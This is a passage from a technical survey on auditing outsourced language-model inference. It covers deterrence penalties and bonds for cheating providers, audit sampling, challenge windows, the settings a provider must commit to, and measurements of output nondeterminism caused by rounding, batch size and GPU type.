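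Even if inference were deterministic, d could be below 1, because a smaller model sometimes produces the same text as the larger one. Suppose that cheating gains $0.002 per request, that auditors check 1% of requests, and that an audit detects 90% of cheats. Then

F > $0.002/(0.01 × 0.9) = $0.222.

The penalty must exceed about $0.22, or 111 times the gain. Halving the audit rate would double this minimum. *ReplayAudit* (2026), a design for auditing outsourced fine-tuning, derives a slightly different condition for a provider that keeps its gain only if the cheating goes undetected. The ratio F/g must exceed (1 − q)/q, where q is the overall chance of detection. In this example, that gives almost the same minimum.

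Providers usually guarantee such penalties with a bond. Each penalty is only twenty-two cents, but the bond has to cover all the penalties that can accumulate before they are collected. A provider that cheats on a million requests a day gains $2,000, and auditors catch it 9,000 times. The bond must therefore be at least $2,000 if penalties are settled daily, or $14,000 if they are settled weekly. The provider can't earn a return on this money elsewhere while it is held as a bond.

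Bonds also become less effective if each penalty takes only a fraction of what is left. Shang, Yu and Chen (2026), in *Repeated-Game Security for Restaking-Based Verifiable Inference*, show that the amount at risk shrinks with every detected offence, while the gain from cheating stays the same. In three inference protocols that satisfied the simple condition above, they estimated that a provider that kept cheating could still earn 1.5% to 8% more than an honest one. Taking the whole bond at the first offence would close this gap, but a single false alarm would cost an honest provider its entire bond. Deterministic inference would make such a rule less dangerous.

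The provider must also be unable to tell which requests will be audited, or it can answer those honestly and cheat on the rest. *A Repeated-Game Framework for Incentives in Decentralized Infrastructure Protocols* (Qazi, 2026) proves that if cheating does not make a provider more likely to fail an audit, no penalty based on passing or failing can deter it. Qazi also counts lost future income as part of the penalty. So in the example above, a provider that would lose $0.15 of later business for each detected cheat needs a bond that covers only the remaining $0.07.

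Auditors can also ask how many checks they need to catch a cheating provider at least once. If each independent audit has a probability p of exposing it, then k audits do so with probability

1 − (1 − p)^k.

Here p is the share of requests on which the provider cheats, multiplied by the detection rate.

| Requests with cheating | Detection rate | p | 10 audits | 100 audits | 1,000 audits | Audits needed for 95% |
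|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 90% | 0.09 | 61% | 99.99% | Nearly 100% | 32 |
| 1% | 90% | 0.009 | 8.6% | 59.5% | 99.99% | 332 |
| 10% | 1% | 0.001 | 1% | 9.5% | 63% | About 3,000 |

The last row is an example from *IMMACULATE* (2026), an auditing framework for language models. Its main advantage is that the number of audits does not depend on how many requests the provider serves. Three thousand checks add negligible overhead to a service that handles billions of requests a day.

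These figures describe the chance of catching the provider at some point, so they give little assurance about a particular answer. *Seal, Then Sample* (2026) notes that the formula applies to repeated audits of the same corruption, while a single request has only one chance of being audited. With a 1% audit rate and 90% detection, a customer who receives one false answer has a 0.9% chance that an audit will expose it. Data availability sampling does much better because its erasure code forces a block producer to withhold about a quarter of the shares to hide one, whereas an inference provider can falsify one answer without falsifying any others.

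### Answers that nobody can take back

A rollup's fraud proof arrives before withdrawn funds are released. Optimism's *Transaction finality* explains that only withdrawals to Ethereum wait seven days, while other transactions become final in about 15 to 30 minutes, and that a successful challenge never reverses the rollup's own chain. Base's *Transaction Finality* describes the same arrangement with a wait of five days, or one day when two different kinds of proof support the claim behind the withdrawal. If a challenger defeats that claim, the user must prove the withdrawal again using a valid one.

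Providers do not hold back streamed answers in this way. The customer reads the first words while the model is still producing the rest, and a program may act on the output within seconds. A fraud proof a week later could get the provider penalized, but it could not undo the advice's influence on the customer or reverse a purchase.

Much of the length of a rollup's dispute window comes from settling disputes on a blockchain. In its *Stage 1 update*, L2BEAT, a site that assesses rollups, considers five days sufficient under most conditions, with one day to overcome economic attacks and four to overcome network delays. A customer and a provider with another way to settle disputes could use a shorter window, and *Don’t Trust, Verify* suggests minutes instead of days. But even minutes are too long for a conversation. *Optimistic TEE-Rollups* (2025) describes a trade-off in which current decentralised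 systems can offer only two of three properties: cryptographic certainty, answers within a second and low checking costs.

Zhang and Wang reply that customers need not wait, because a rational provider will already have answered honestly. Customers may reasonably rely on this when using a cheap service, but it does not protect them against a provider that miscalculates, has a bug, or stands to gain more from a false answer than it could lose.

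With delayed payment, the provider would deliver the answer immediately but receive its fee after the challenge window, so the customer could withhold the fee if the answer was wrong. This works well if a refund is an adequate remedy, but withholding $0.002 does little for someone who lost $10,000 on a bad trade. It also lets dishonest customers dispute correct answers to avoid paying, so customers may have to post a bond too.

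Whether a use of AI inference can accommodate a challenge window depends on whether the actions taken on the answer before the window closes can be reversed, have effects that can be compensated, or are irreversible. *FinalityBench* (2026), a test of how AI agents handle payments that are not yet final, builds on the same distinction. An agent in this test can be right about a payment and still lose the value of the goods by acting too early.

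| Use | Can it wait for a challenge window? |
|---|---|
| Labelling an archive of documents overnight | Yes, the customer can replace bad labels before using them |
| Testing a model for a published comparison | Yes, publication can wait |
| Deciding the outcome of a prediction market | Yes, a contract can hold the money |
| Drafting a letter | Yes, as long as nobody sends it |
| Live chat or a voice assistant | No, the person has already received the answer |
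| An agent that makes payments or deletes files | Only if it delays those actions |

Agents could do part of their work immediately and delay only the irreversible step. For instance, a travel booking agent could compare flights right away and buy the ticket after the challenge window closed, though the price might have changed by then.

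## What a provider would have to commit to

A dispute game over a rollup starts from a program and an input that both sides have already accepted. For an AI answer, the provider would have to commit to the chat template, system prompt and seed as well as the weights, because the same weights can produce different text if any of these changes. If the commitment omits these settings, a provider that changed something can claim that the auditor used the wrong ones.

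### Three published commitments

Yao, Su and colleagues (2026), in *TAO*, describe a dispute system for neural networks that allows small numerical differences. The model's owner first computes two Merkle roots. The weight root r_w covers the weight tensors, and each leaf is a hash of one tensor's raw bytes, number format, shape and memory layout. The graph root r_g covers the operators, and each leaf records an operator's type, its settings and where its inputs come from. For an input x with output y, the provider then posts

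C = H(r_w ‖ r_g ‖ H(x) ‖ H(y) ‖ meta),

where H is SHA-256 and ‖ joins values end to end. The last part, meta, states the type of device, the versions of the kernels (the low-level programs that carry out the operators), the number formats and the length of the challenge window. The owner also commits in advance to a tolerance for each operator, so neither side can change it during a dispute.

A provider that rounds the weights to 4 bits changes r_w, and one that drops a layer changes r_g. But C doesn't show how the customer's message became x. Tokenizers and chat templates are not tensor operators, so they lie outside the graph, and a hash of the tokens shows only what the model received. C also omits the sampling rule. This mattered little in the tests, where the language model predicted only one token. For longer texts, Yao and colleagues suggest committing to a tie-break rule for when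 two tokens score almost equally and honest machines might disagree.

Cankaya (2026), in *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs*, has a different purpose, which is to let rival states check each other's compliance with an agreement on AI development. The operator of a data centre might hide extra computation there, so the auditor wants to reproduce every bit. On NVIDIA processors this requires a record of

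1. the hardware model,
2. the exact weights in the number format in use,
3. how the operator splits the model across processors, separately for prefill and decode,
4. the software versions and any custom kernels,
5. the number of requests in the batch at each forward pass.

If one pass mixes prefill and decode, the operator must also record which phase each request is in and how long its sequence is. The list assumes that every kernel adds numbers in a fixed order. It omits temperature and other sampling settings because it covers only the arithmetic.

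The longest list of commitments is in a design for commercial models with secret weights by Song, an independent researcher working alone. It covers the weights as deployed, their number formats, the graph, the tokenizer, the templates, hidden prompts and other inserted text, the sampling rule and its secret key, the rules that force output into a format such as JSON, the stop rules, and the rounding tolerances. It does not fix the hardware or the kernel versions, since it accepts any kernel that rounds within the committed tolerance. The first version excludes sampling settings chosen by the user, and its prototype excludes stop phrases supplied by the user, although ordinary API requests often contain both.

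### The combined list

The three lists overlap less than one might expect, because each leaves out what its own test or purpose did not need.

| Item | Yao and colleagues | Cankaya | Song | What goes unnoticed without it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weights in the deployed number format | Yes | Yes | Yes | Another model, or a 4-bit copy of the right one |
| Computation graph | Yes | Through the software | Yes | Skipped layers, early exit, fewer active parts |
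| Tokenizer and chat template | No | No | Yes | Missing or doubled control markers, an outdated template |
| Hidden prompts and context rules | No | No | Yes | A new system prompt, less reasoning, dropped turns |
| Sampling rule and seed | Tie-breaks only | No | Yes | An ignored temperature, or a hand-picked answer |
| Stop rules | No | No | Yes | Answers cut short to save computation |
| Software and kernels | Yes | Yes | No | Cheap approximations passed off as rounding |
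| Hardware and parallel layout | Device type | Yes | No | Deviations blamed on a different machine |
| Batch size | No | Yes | No | Deviations blamed on other requests, or undeclared extra work |
| Tolerances | Yes | Not needed | Yes | Low-precision results excused by a wider limit |
| Request | Yes | Yes | Yes | An answer to a shortened or different prompt |
| Output | Yes | Yes | Yes | Text altered after the model produced it |
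| Trace | During a dispute | One late value | Yes | Intermediate values made up for the audit |

A provider would have to commit to the number format as well as the weights, because a converted copy is a different model. The proofs in *Seal, Then Sample* cover a version of the model that uses whole-number arithmetic, which chose the same top token as the original at about 85% of the tested positions. A commitment to the converted copy is therefore of little use for checking an engine that serves the original. In *IMMACULATE*, the provider commits to the full-precision model it advertises and, with each answer, to the logits its engine produced, so an auditor can compare those logits with the advertised model's.

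Providers can use different templates with the same weights. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) compared public endpoints for Llama 3.1 8B with a reference copy and found that two used an older template with an older system prompt. This probably explained much of the difference in output. Comparing weight roots would not have revealed the older template.

The commitment must name the sampling method as well as the seed, because the same seed can produce different tokens under different methods. The method described earlier compares one random number with the tokens' shares of the probability range. vLLM instead uses the Gumbel-Max method, which adds separate random noise to each logit and picks the token with the highest total. Suppose the logits are 2, 1 and 0, the temperature is 1, and the seed gives noise of −0.5, 0.9 and 0.3. The totals are 1.5, 1.9 and 0.3, so vLLM picks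 the second token. An engine using the earlier method could turn the same seed into a draw of 0.4 and pick the first. For standard speculative decoding, Karvonen and colleagues say the provider must also record whether each token was an accepted draft, a replacement for a rejected one, or an extra token from the large model.

The commitment has to include hardware, software and batch size, even though a provider can change all three without cheating anyone, because a dishonest provider could otherwise blame them for discrepancies in its outputs. If the auditor doesn't know the batch size, for example, it has to allow for the rounding differences that batching can cause, and the provider can hide a small deviation among them. With batch-invariant kernels, the auditor doesn't need the batch size to reproduce an answer. But Cankaya points out that the outputs then contain no information about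 the batch size, which is a drawback for an auditor looking for undeclared work.

The request needs an agreed encoding as well as a hash. A missing system message and an empty one may lead to different prompts, so Song's encoding keeps them distinct. The customer also adds a random number to each request, which stops the provider from returning an old answer with its old proof. The commitment should also include the number of tokens, since customers pay by the token and cannot count hidden reasoning tokens. *CommitLLM*, a protocol for open-weight models by LambdaClass and the Center for Cryptography and Distributed Systems, includes this count in its receipt, along with the prompt, the sampling randomness, the deployment settings and the trace.

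A provider can commit to the trace in several ways. Song puts every tensor that passes between blocks of the computation into a Merkle tree. Cankaya suggests hashing one tensor from the last layer at the last position of a long text, since nearly any earlier change would alter it. This takes little compute, but it works only if inference is bitwise reproducible, because two different hashes don't show how much the runs differed. A check that allows small differences therefore needs the values themselves, and the provider has to keep them until the audit period ends. In Yao and colleagues' scheme, the provider at first commits only to the input and output, and commits to intermediate values only if someone starts a dispute.

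Hidden prompts raise a privacy problem that weights do not. Anyone can try to guess a short system prompt, hash each guess and compare the result with the published value. Song therefore mixes a random value, called a salt, into the commitment to the prompts.

### Public and private weights

Anyone can download an open-weight model's files, compute the weight root by the published rule and compare it with the provider's. In LambdaClass' protocol, the verifier derives the root from the public files instead of trusting the provider for it. This case is the closest to the wallet's state root, since independent parties can calculate the same value. A provider that serves a 4-bit version must also publish that version or an exact recipe for producing it, because its root will differ from the original model's.

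With private weights, nobody outside the provider can recompute the root. The commitment still prevents the provider from quietly switching models later and lets two customers confirm that they are using the same one. But it doesn't show which model that is. If the provider committed to a small model from the start and advertised it as a large one, every later check would succeed. As *Seal, Then Sample* puts it, a commitment binds "particular weights, not a marketing name". *Hollow-LLM Attack* (Gong, Liu and Li, 2026) showed that a provider can even commit to private weights that have the advertised architecture and parameter count but cost far less to run, and still produce valid proofs.

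Someone other than the provider would therefore have to connect the root to a model people know. An evaluator with access to the files could compute the root, run its tests on those files, and publish the scores with the root. Customers would then know how the committed model performs, though they would have to trust the evaluator.

### Committing before the audit

Suppose a provider answers 1,000 requests with a cheaper model than the one it advertises, and an auditor then asks for the traces of ten. If the provider has committed to nothing, it can run the advertised model on only those ten texts and hand over genuine activations, which takes 1% of the work of running it on all 1,000. If it must commit to a trace with every answer, it has to run the advertised model on all 1,000 texts or risk getting caught.

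Liu tested this difference in *Committed SAE-Feature Traces for Audited-Session Substitution Detection in Hosted LLMs* (2026). In Liu's protocol, the provider sends a Merkle root with each answer. Each leaf holds a short summary of the model's activations at one token position, along with the model's name, hashes of the request and the answer, a random number and the provider's public key. The auditor then chooses which positions to open. On three models with 1.7 to 9 billion parameters, the check rejected all 17 substitution attempts. All 17 passed a comparable check in which the provider was asked for activations only after answering. This second result follows from the set-up, because nothing tied the activations to the text that customers had received.

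A provider can still get around Liu's check by serving the substitute model's text and running the advertised model alongside it to make the commitment. On Liu's test system, this took 97% as long as honest service, so the provider had little to gain. The figure may differ on other systems, and Liu acknowledges that the commitment does not prove that the values came from the request being served.

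The order also matters when a formula selects the samples. A protocol can avoid waiting for an auditor by deriving the positions to check from the commitment itself. A dishonest provider can then make up a trace, compute which positions the formula selects, and start again if they would expose it. Suppose 30% of a long trace is false and the formula selects ten positions. The probability that all ten miss the false parts is 0.7^10, or 2.8%, so the provider succeeds after about 35 attempts on average. *Seal, Then Sample* measured 12.5 milliseconds per attempt on GPT-2, a small model, so 35 attempts would take less than half a second.

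The remedy is to select what gets checked using randomness that the provider can neither predict nor choose. In *ReplayAudit*, the provider seals its fine-tuning records, and the auditor then selects steps using the next value from drand, a public source of random numbers. *IMMACULATE* needs no such source, because the auditor poses as an ordinary customer and reveals itself only after it has the answer and the commitment. Either way, the provider must be limited to one commitment per request and one selection per commitment. Otherwise it could register many commitments and pick one later, or retry until it gets a favourable selection. Refusing to open the selected positions must also count against the provider, or it will refuse whenever the selection is unfavourable.

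### Consistency, generation and truth

Several checks ask the provider for compressed activations and compare them with those of a reference copy run on the same text. A match shows that the model produces these activations when given this text, but not that the model wrote the text. As Karvonen and colleagues point out, a provider could get a perfect score by writing anything it liked and running the advertised model over it once.

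Suppose a customer asks which laptop to buy, and the model would name brand A with a probability of 40%, brand B with 35% and brand C with 25%. A provider paid by brand C could name it every time, and no single answer would look improbable under the model. But if the commitment fixes the seed and the sampling method, only one brand is correct for a given request, apart from near-ties. In tests by Karvonen and colleagues, more than 98% of tokens matched exactly under a shared seed.

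The provider must not be free to choose that seed, because it could then try new ones until brand C came up, which would take four attempts on average. In Song's design, the sampling noise depends partly on a random number that the provider draws for each attempt, and Song explicitly excludes this kind of retrying from the guarantee. Having the customer send the seed with the request would prevent it.

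Even a text that matches the seed does not show what ran on the provider's machines. The provider may have used speculative decoding, which is legitimate if every token follows the committed rule. Song therefore claims only that the provider has a trace that complies with the commitment. That is enough for a customer who wants the advertised model's answer, but not for Cankaya's auditor, who wants to know what the hardware was doing.

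None of these checks shows that an answer is true. An account balance on a blockchain is whatever the agreed rules produce, so correct execution guarantees a correct balance. But a model can execute every operator correctly and still name Sydney as the capital of Australia, and no fraud proof could then succeed against that answer. The same applies to an accurate summary of a false document.

### Updates, routing, tools and conversations

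Providers change their systems often, and a change to any item on the list creates a new version with a new commitment. Song separates the parts that change rarely from those that change often. One root covers the weights, the graph and the tokenizer, and a much smaller commitment covers the hidden prompts, templates and sampling key. A provider that edits its system prompt can reuse the commitment to the weights. The provider has to state which exact version produced each answer, because a label such as "latest" may refer to another model by the time somebody checks the answer. Customers would also need a public list of versions, so that a provider could not show different commitments to different customers.

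Some providers route easy questions to a small model and hard ones to a large model. If they disclose this, it is part of the service, but the answer must still name the version that ran. For clients to check whether a question should have gone to the large model, the provider would also have to commit to the routing rule, including the weights of any model that makes the choice. Song likewise requires a separate commitment for text from other models, such as summaries of hidden reasoning.

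The provider has to record the exact text that a tool returned and treat it as part of the input, because a re-executor cannot rely on getting the same result again. A web search, for example, may return something else an hour later. Song's encoding marks tool results as a separate type of text so that a web page cannot insert control markers into the prompt. The guarantee does not cover whether the result was true. The tool's operator would have to sign the result to rule out that the provider invented it.

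In a conversation, each answer depends on everything that came before, including hidden reasoning. Song links the turns in the way that block headers link blocks. After turn i, the provider publishes a hash of

- the model version, the session and the turn number,
- the hash from turn i − 1,
- hashes of the message, the answer and the hidden history,
- a random value that keeps the hidden history secret.

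If the provider dropped the second turn from the hidden history before answering the fifth, the history would no longer match the earlier hash. An update in the middle of a conversation is also visible, since the next hash covers both the new version and the old hash. But the customer has to keep the most recent hash. Otherwise the provider could return to turn 3 and continue as if turns 4 and 5 had never happened, and the resulting chain would be valid.

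## Measurements of how far repeated inference runs differ

A provider's commitment has to cover hardware, software and batch size because each of these can change a model's output without anyone cheating. Several groups have run the same model on the same input many times to measure how much the output changes. Most of the differences they found start with rounding.

### Rounding and the order of addition

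A 32-bit floating-point number holds about seven significant decimal digits. Near 100 million, the values that this format can represent are 8 apart. Adding 1 to −100,000,000 should give −99,999,999, but the computer rounds this back to −100,000,000. The position of the brackets therefore affects the result:

(100,000,000 − 100,000,000) + 1 = 1

100,000,000 + (−100,000,000 + 1) = 0

Floating-point addition is not associative, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give a different result. Language models usually run in formats coarser than 32-bit floating point (FP32), which makes the differences larger. BF16, a common 16-bit format, has 7 fraction bits, while FP32 has 23. Between 1 and 2, BF16 values are 1/128 apart.

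Each number in the output of a matrix multiplication is a sum of thousands of products, and a GPU can divide this sum among its cores in different ways. Suppose the products are 100,000,000, 1, −100,000,000 and 1, which add up to exactly 2. A single core that adds them from left to right gets 1. If two cores each add half of the list, they get 100,000,000 and −100,000,000, which add up to 0.

### What changes the order

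Batch size matters because GPU software is designed to keep all the cores busy. A large batch provides enough work to give each core whole sums. A small batch has too few sums to occupy every core, so the software often splits each sum among several cores, as in the example above. *LLM-42* (Gond, Kamath and colleagues, 2026) lists the standard matrix multiplication and normalization routines among those whose results depend on batch size.

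The choice of kernel also depends on the machine. Some software times several versions of a kernel when it starts and keeps the fastest. *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* (Cooper, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) reports such a search on three types of NVIDIA GPU, the A100, L40S and H100. The search selected the same version on all three for only three of nine matrix shapes. Repeating it on a single GPU changed the selection for one of the nine shapes, because some versions were almost equally fast.

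GPU types also differ in their circuits. Tensor cores, which multiply small blocks of matrices, add products in an order fixed in the hardware. On an A100, one such operation adds eight BF16 products to a running total, according to Cankaya. Other GPU generations use different groupings and internal precision.

Operators can divide a large model among several GPUs in two ways. Tensor parallelism splits each matrix, so the GPUs have to add their partial sums, and the number of GPUs affects the rounding. Pipeline parallelism gives each GPU its own layers and passes the results along unchanged. Cankaya ran Mistral Small 3 with pipeline parallelism on one, two and four A100s and got identical results.

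Expert routing can turn a tiny rounding difference into a large one. In a mixture-of-experts model, each layer contains many small networks called experts, and a router sends each token to a few of them. If two experts have almost the same score, rounding can decide which one the router selects, and therefore which weights process the token. In *IsoMoE*, Gu, Wang and colleagues (2026) introduced rounding-sized differences into a model that selects eight experts per layer, and 15.8% of its routing decisions changed. Using FP32 for the router reduced this only to 13.5%. Karvonen and colleagues point out that some models also limit how many tokens an expert can take, so other customers' requests can affect which expert processes a token. Exact arithmetic would not remove this dependence.

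### From a rounding difference to a different word

Most of these experiments use greedy decoding (temperature 0), which always picks the token with the highest logit, so random sampling cannot cause differences between runs. The chosen token can then change only if rounding shifts the gap between the two highest logits by more than the gap itself.

Cooper and colleagues measured these gaps at 2.6 million positions. The median gap was between 4 and 19, depending on the model, but about 1% of positions had a gap below 0.1. Moving a BF16 model to another type of GPU shifted the gap by a median of 0.063. For small shifts, this gives a simple estimate. If Δ is the shift and ρ is the share of positions per unit of gap, the probability of a different token at one position is

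p ≈ ½ρΔ,

where the factor of ½ reflects that only a shift towards the second-placed token can change the choice. The probability that two texts of L tokens differ somewhere is 1 − (1 − p)^L. With ρ = 0.1 and Δ = 0.063, p is about 0.3%. Two texts of 500 tokens then differ with a probability of 79%, and two texts of 5,000 tokens almost certainly differ. In FP32, a typical shift is 0.000036, which reduces the probability for 5,000 tokens to 0.9%. Cooper and colleagues used a fuller version of this calculation, and their predictions were typically about 1.5 times the rates they measured.

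One changed token usually affects everything after it, because the model is continuing a different text. Gond and colleagues ran 350 requests through Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct one at a time, then repeated them on a busy server. The two outputs for a request often matched for hundreds of tokens, but after the first difference, most differed again almost immediately.

Rounding also affects sampling at higher temperatures, since it changes the token probabilities. In *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026), Fu, Martínez and colleagues repeated each test 50 times on three NVIDIA GPUs and Huawei's Ascend 910. The probabilities varied most when they were between 20% and 80%. If there are only two plausible tokens, a small change in the gap between their logits changes a probability p by about p(1 − p) times as much. A change of 0.06 in the gap therefore moves a probability of 50% by 1.5 percentage points,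 but a probability of 99% by only 0.06 points.

### How often greedy runs differ

The AI company Thinking Machines published a widely cited measurement in *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (September 2025). It ran Qwen3-235B, a large open-weight model, 1,000 times on the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" with greedy decoding, generating 1,000 tokens each time. The runs produced 80 different texts, the most common of which appeared 78 times. All 1,000 outputs were identical for the first 102 tokens. Then 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight gave it as "New York City", which are both correct but result in different hashes.

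The researchers concluded that the main cause of such differences is the number of other requests on the server, which changes the batch size. With batch-invariant kernels, all 1,000 texts were identical. Many people had attributed the differences to GPU cores finishing their work in an unpredictable order, but multiplying the same two matrices 1,000 times on a GPU gave the same bits every time. This is strong evidence about the cause, but the figure of 80 comes from one prompt and one model.

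In *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*, Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025) ran four models of 7 to 8 billion parameters in 12 configurations, combining two types of GPU, two or four GPUs, and three batch sizes. The table gives the standard deviation across these configurations for two of the models on AIME'24, a set of 30 competition mathematics problems. FP16 is a 16-bit format with 10 fractional bits.

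| Model and measure | BF16 | FP16 | FP32 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B (reasoning), accuracy | 9.15 points | 5.74 points | 0 |
| The same model, length of answer | 9,190 tokens | 5,990 tokens | 0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct (no long reasoning), accuracy | 1.71 points | 0 | 0 |
| The same model, length of answer | 211 tokens | 48 tokens | 0 |

The reasoning model writes much longer texts, which gives rounding more chances to change a token. In one case, one run gave "know" a probability of 49.75% and "have" 43.91%, while another gave "have" 46.65% and "know" 46.64%. The differences in accuracy look large partly because AIME'24 has so few problems that each is worth 3.3 points. On MATH500, a larger set, more than 90% of the reasoning model's BF16 answers differed somewhere between configurations, but the standard deviation of its accuracy was only about one point. A customer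 who wants correct solutions might not notice such differences, but a check that compares hashes would reject nearly all of these answers. With FP32, only 2.2% of the answers differed, but Yuan and colleagues say that FP32 doubles memory use and running time.

Yuan and colleagues found more variation with small batches when they compared different configurations, while Fu and colleagues found more with large batches when they repeated runs at a fixed batch size. These studies do not provide a simple rule for how batch size affects variation.

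Cooper and colleagues found that outputs differed more often between GPU types than between repeated runs on the same GPU. They ran three BF16 models on four benchmarks, with identical software on an A100, an L40S and an H100. Depending on the model and benchmark, between 31% and 100% of problems produced different texts under greedy decoding on at least two of the GPUs, with a median of about 85%. When they repeated runs on the same GPU with differently composed batches, up to 25% of the texts differed.

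### The conditions that fix every bit

Cankaya, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, tested whether the differences disappear when all relevant conditions are the same. The experiments used rented NVIDIA GPUs and unmodified versions of two common inference programs, vLLM and Hugging Face Transformers, with no reproducibility settings turned on. Prompts were typically 10,000 tokens long. When comparing decoding under different conditions, Cankaya fed the model the same tokens each time so that an early difference in wording could not affect later results. Cankaya compared log-probabilities and, in some tests, intermediate values such as the key vectors used in attention.

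In Cankaya's tests, repeated runs gave identical bits when the GPU type, software, quantization format and its kernel, tensor-parallel layout and batch size were the same. Changing the physical GPU made no difference, even between two A100s that came from different cloud companies and had different connectors. The tests included Mistral, Qwen, Kimi, DeepSeek and GLM models in 16-bit to 4-bit formats. Three mixture-of-experts models, including GLM-4.6, gave identical log-probabilities with contexts of about 120,000 tokens.

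The exceptions were some models with integer quantization. Cankaya traced them to kernels that use atomic additions, in which several cores add to the same total in the order they finish. That order changes from run to run with details such as memory delays. Qwen 3 8B, quantized with the GPTQ method, gave identical results with vLLM's usual kernel for that format. With that kernel switched off, vLLM fell back on one that uses atomic additions, and repeated runs differed. Kimi-K2-Thinking also gave varying results because of its 4-bit format. Cankaya found no other source of true nondeterminism.

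Cankaya then changed the conditions one at a time:

- Moving from version 12.8 to 12.9 of CUDA, NVIDIA's programming software, changed nothing on an A100, but moving from 11.8 to 12.1 changed the intermediate values by 1% to 5%.
- Adding other requests to the batch usually changed the result, but their content never did.
- During prefill, batch size stopped mattering for prompts longer than about 4,000 tokens.
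- During decoding, neighbouring batch sizes such as 4 and 5 sometimes gave identical results, though less often as the text grew longer.

The number format had the largest effect on rounding, followed by the attention software and the type of GPU. Batch size and tensor-parallel layout had smaller effects. Because rounding depends on the hardware and software, an auditor could use it to test a provider's claims about them.

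The experiments covered only inference on NVIDIA GPUs. Training uses atomic additions more often, so the result may not carry over to it. Other work suggests that some systems need a longer list of conditions. Gu and colleagues studied llama.cpp, an engine that can run some experts on the GPU and the rest on the CPU, depending on how much GPU memory is free at startup. When an idle program occupied 4 GiB of that memory, only 3 of 16 greedy answers stayed the same. After they removed the program and restarted the engine, all 16 original answers came back. An operator of such an engine would also have to record where each expert ran, and software that picks kernels by timing them would have to record its choices.

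Qin, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Vosti*, compared complete sets of logits on a single H200 GPU and found further conditions under which runs differ. With vLLM's default settings and Llama 3.1 8B, logits were identical in 49 of 90 comparisons when a prompt was split into different chunks, and in only 3 of 14 when cached attention data was reused. Generating a text token by token gave the same logits as processing the finished text in one pass at only 53 of 384 positions. This is the greatest difficulty for auditors, because a re-executor who uses the single pass, which takes less compute, can get different bits from an honest provider even on the same GPU with the same software. The deterministic modes of vLLM and another engine, SGLang, removed many of the mismatches, but with Gemma 3 4B all four tested configurations of these modes still produced some mismatches in every category.

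### Three meanings of nondeterminism

People use the word "nondeterminism" for three different things, each of which calls for a different remedy.

| Meaning | What differs between runs | What makes a rerun match |
|---|---|---|
| Random sampling | The random numbers used to choose a token | The same seed and sampling method |
| Dependence on unrecorded conditions | Batch size, GPU type, kernels, layout or cache use | Recording the conditions and recreating them |
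| Irreproducible scheduling | The order in which cores finish an atomic addition | Kernels that add in a fixed order |

The 80 texts about Feynman are an example of differences caused by unrecorded conditions. Greedy decoding had removed random sampling, and the researchers found that a typical forward pass contains no atomic additions. The server's computation was deterministic in that the same set of requests would have produced the same results, but each user sees only one of those requests.

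Unrecorded conditions unrelated to rounding can also make runs differ, and a more precise number format does not remove these differences. The chat template of Llama 3.2 normally inserts the current date into the system prompt. Cooper and colleagues noticed that when a series of tests ran past midnight, the model received different prompts on the two days. As a result, up to 37.6% of prompts appeared to diverge between GPUs when they would otherwise have matched. They fixed the date for their reported results.

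An auditor can therefore ask a provider that blames a mismatch on nondeterminism which of the three it means. A provider can record the seed and batch size, so if either is missing, its records are incomplete. Only atomic additions make a run impossible to repeat from complete records, and Cankaya found that they are rare in current inference engines.

### A dispute between two honest providers

Suppose two honest providers have committed to the same weights, but one uses A100 GPUs and the other uses L40S GPUs. A customer sends both the Feynman prompt, gets "Queens, New York" from one and "New York City" from the other, and starts a dispute game. To keep the numbers small, assume the disputed computation has 1,024 operators. The first two, a token lookup and a normalization, give the same bits on both machines, but the third, a matrix multiplication, gives different bits. All later states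 depend on its result, so assume their hashes differ too.

The referee finds that the commitments differ at states 512, 256, 128, 64, 32, 16, 8 and 4, match at state 2, and differ at state 3. After ten rounds, the game has identified step 3, just as it would if one provider had cheated there, although nobody has. Step 3 comes long before the model chose between "Queens" and "New York City".

The referee now has to run step 3. Badash, Boneh and colleagues (2026), in *Hawkeye*, give a small example of what can happen. They multiply the entries of (65504, 1, −65504, 1) by those of (1, 0.001, 1, 0.001) and add the four products. The exact answer is 0.002. They report that the tensor cores of an A100 return 0.0020 and those of an L40S return 0. If step 3 contains this sum, the verdict depends on the referee's arithmetic:

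| How the referee adds | Result | Whose claim fails |
|---|---|---|
| Like the A100 | 0.0020 | The L40S provider's |
| Like the L40S | 0 | The A100 provider's |
| In FP32, from left to right | 0.001 | Both |

In the last case, the referee loses the first 0.001 when adding it to 65504, but keeps the second because the large numbers have already cancelled.

An honest server is not guaranteed to win here because the commitment specifies a matrix multiplication but not how to round it, so several results are equally legitimate. The referee would still take the loser's bond, so someone could exploit this by challenging honest providers whose GPUs round differently from the referee's. Badash and colleagues conclude that comparing an auditor's output with the original is not enough, because a correct computation may not match it bit for bit.

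Random audits that compare hashes have the same problem. Suppose that every cheat fails an audit, but so does a share f of honest answers. The earlier condition for deterrence, F > g/(a × d), then has 1 − f in place of the detection rate d, because only the extra failures deter cheating:

F > g/(a(1 − f)).

If auditors check 1% of requests (a), cheating gains a provider $0.002 per request (g), and f is 85%, roughly the median in the tests by Cooper and colleagues, the penalty F must exceed $1.33. An honest provider would then lose an average of $0.011 per request, nearly six times the gain from cheating, and could not afford to take part.

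### What the measurements leave open about production fleets

These percentages do not measure how often honest answers from a commercial endpoint would fail such an audit. Yuan, Cooper, Fu and their colleagues measured output differences only in models with at most 12 billion parameters, and Cooper's and Fu's groups ran each model on a single GPU. Thinking Machines used a much larger model but only one prompt. All of these researchers could set or observe conditions that an outside customer cannot see.

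Karvonen and colleagues note that real deployments often mix inference software, custom kernels and several types of GPU. A provider might send the same customer's requests to different data centres, update its software gradually across thousands of machines, or move traffic to other hardware when demand rises. To estimate the rate of honest mismatches, an auditor would need to know how often each combination serves requests and how much results differ between combinations. Even the provider may not know this if it does not record the batch size and kernels used for each forward pass.

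The laboratory results also do not show how many commercial endpoints use batch-invariant kernels and how many still rely on atomic additions. An endpoint that returns the same text 100 times may use reproducible kernels, but it may also have had little traffic during the test or returned a stored answer.

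## Dispute systems that make inference reproduce bit for bit

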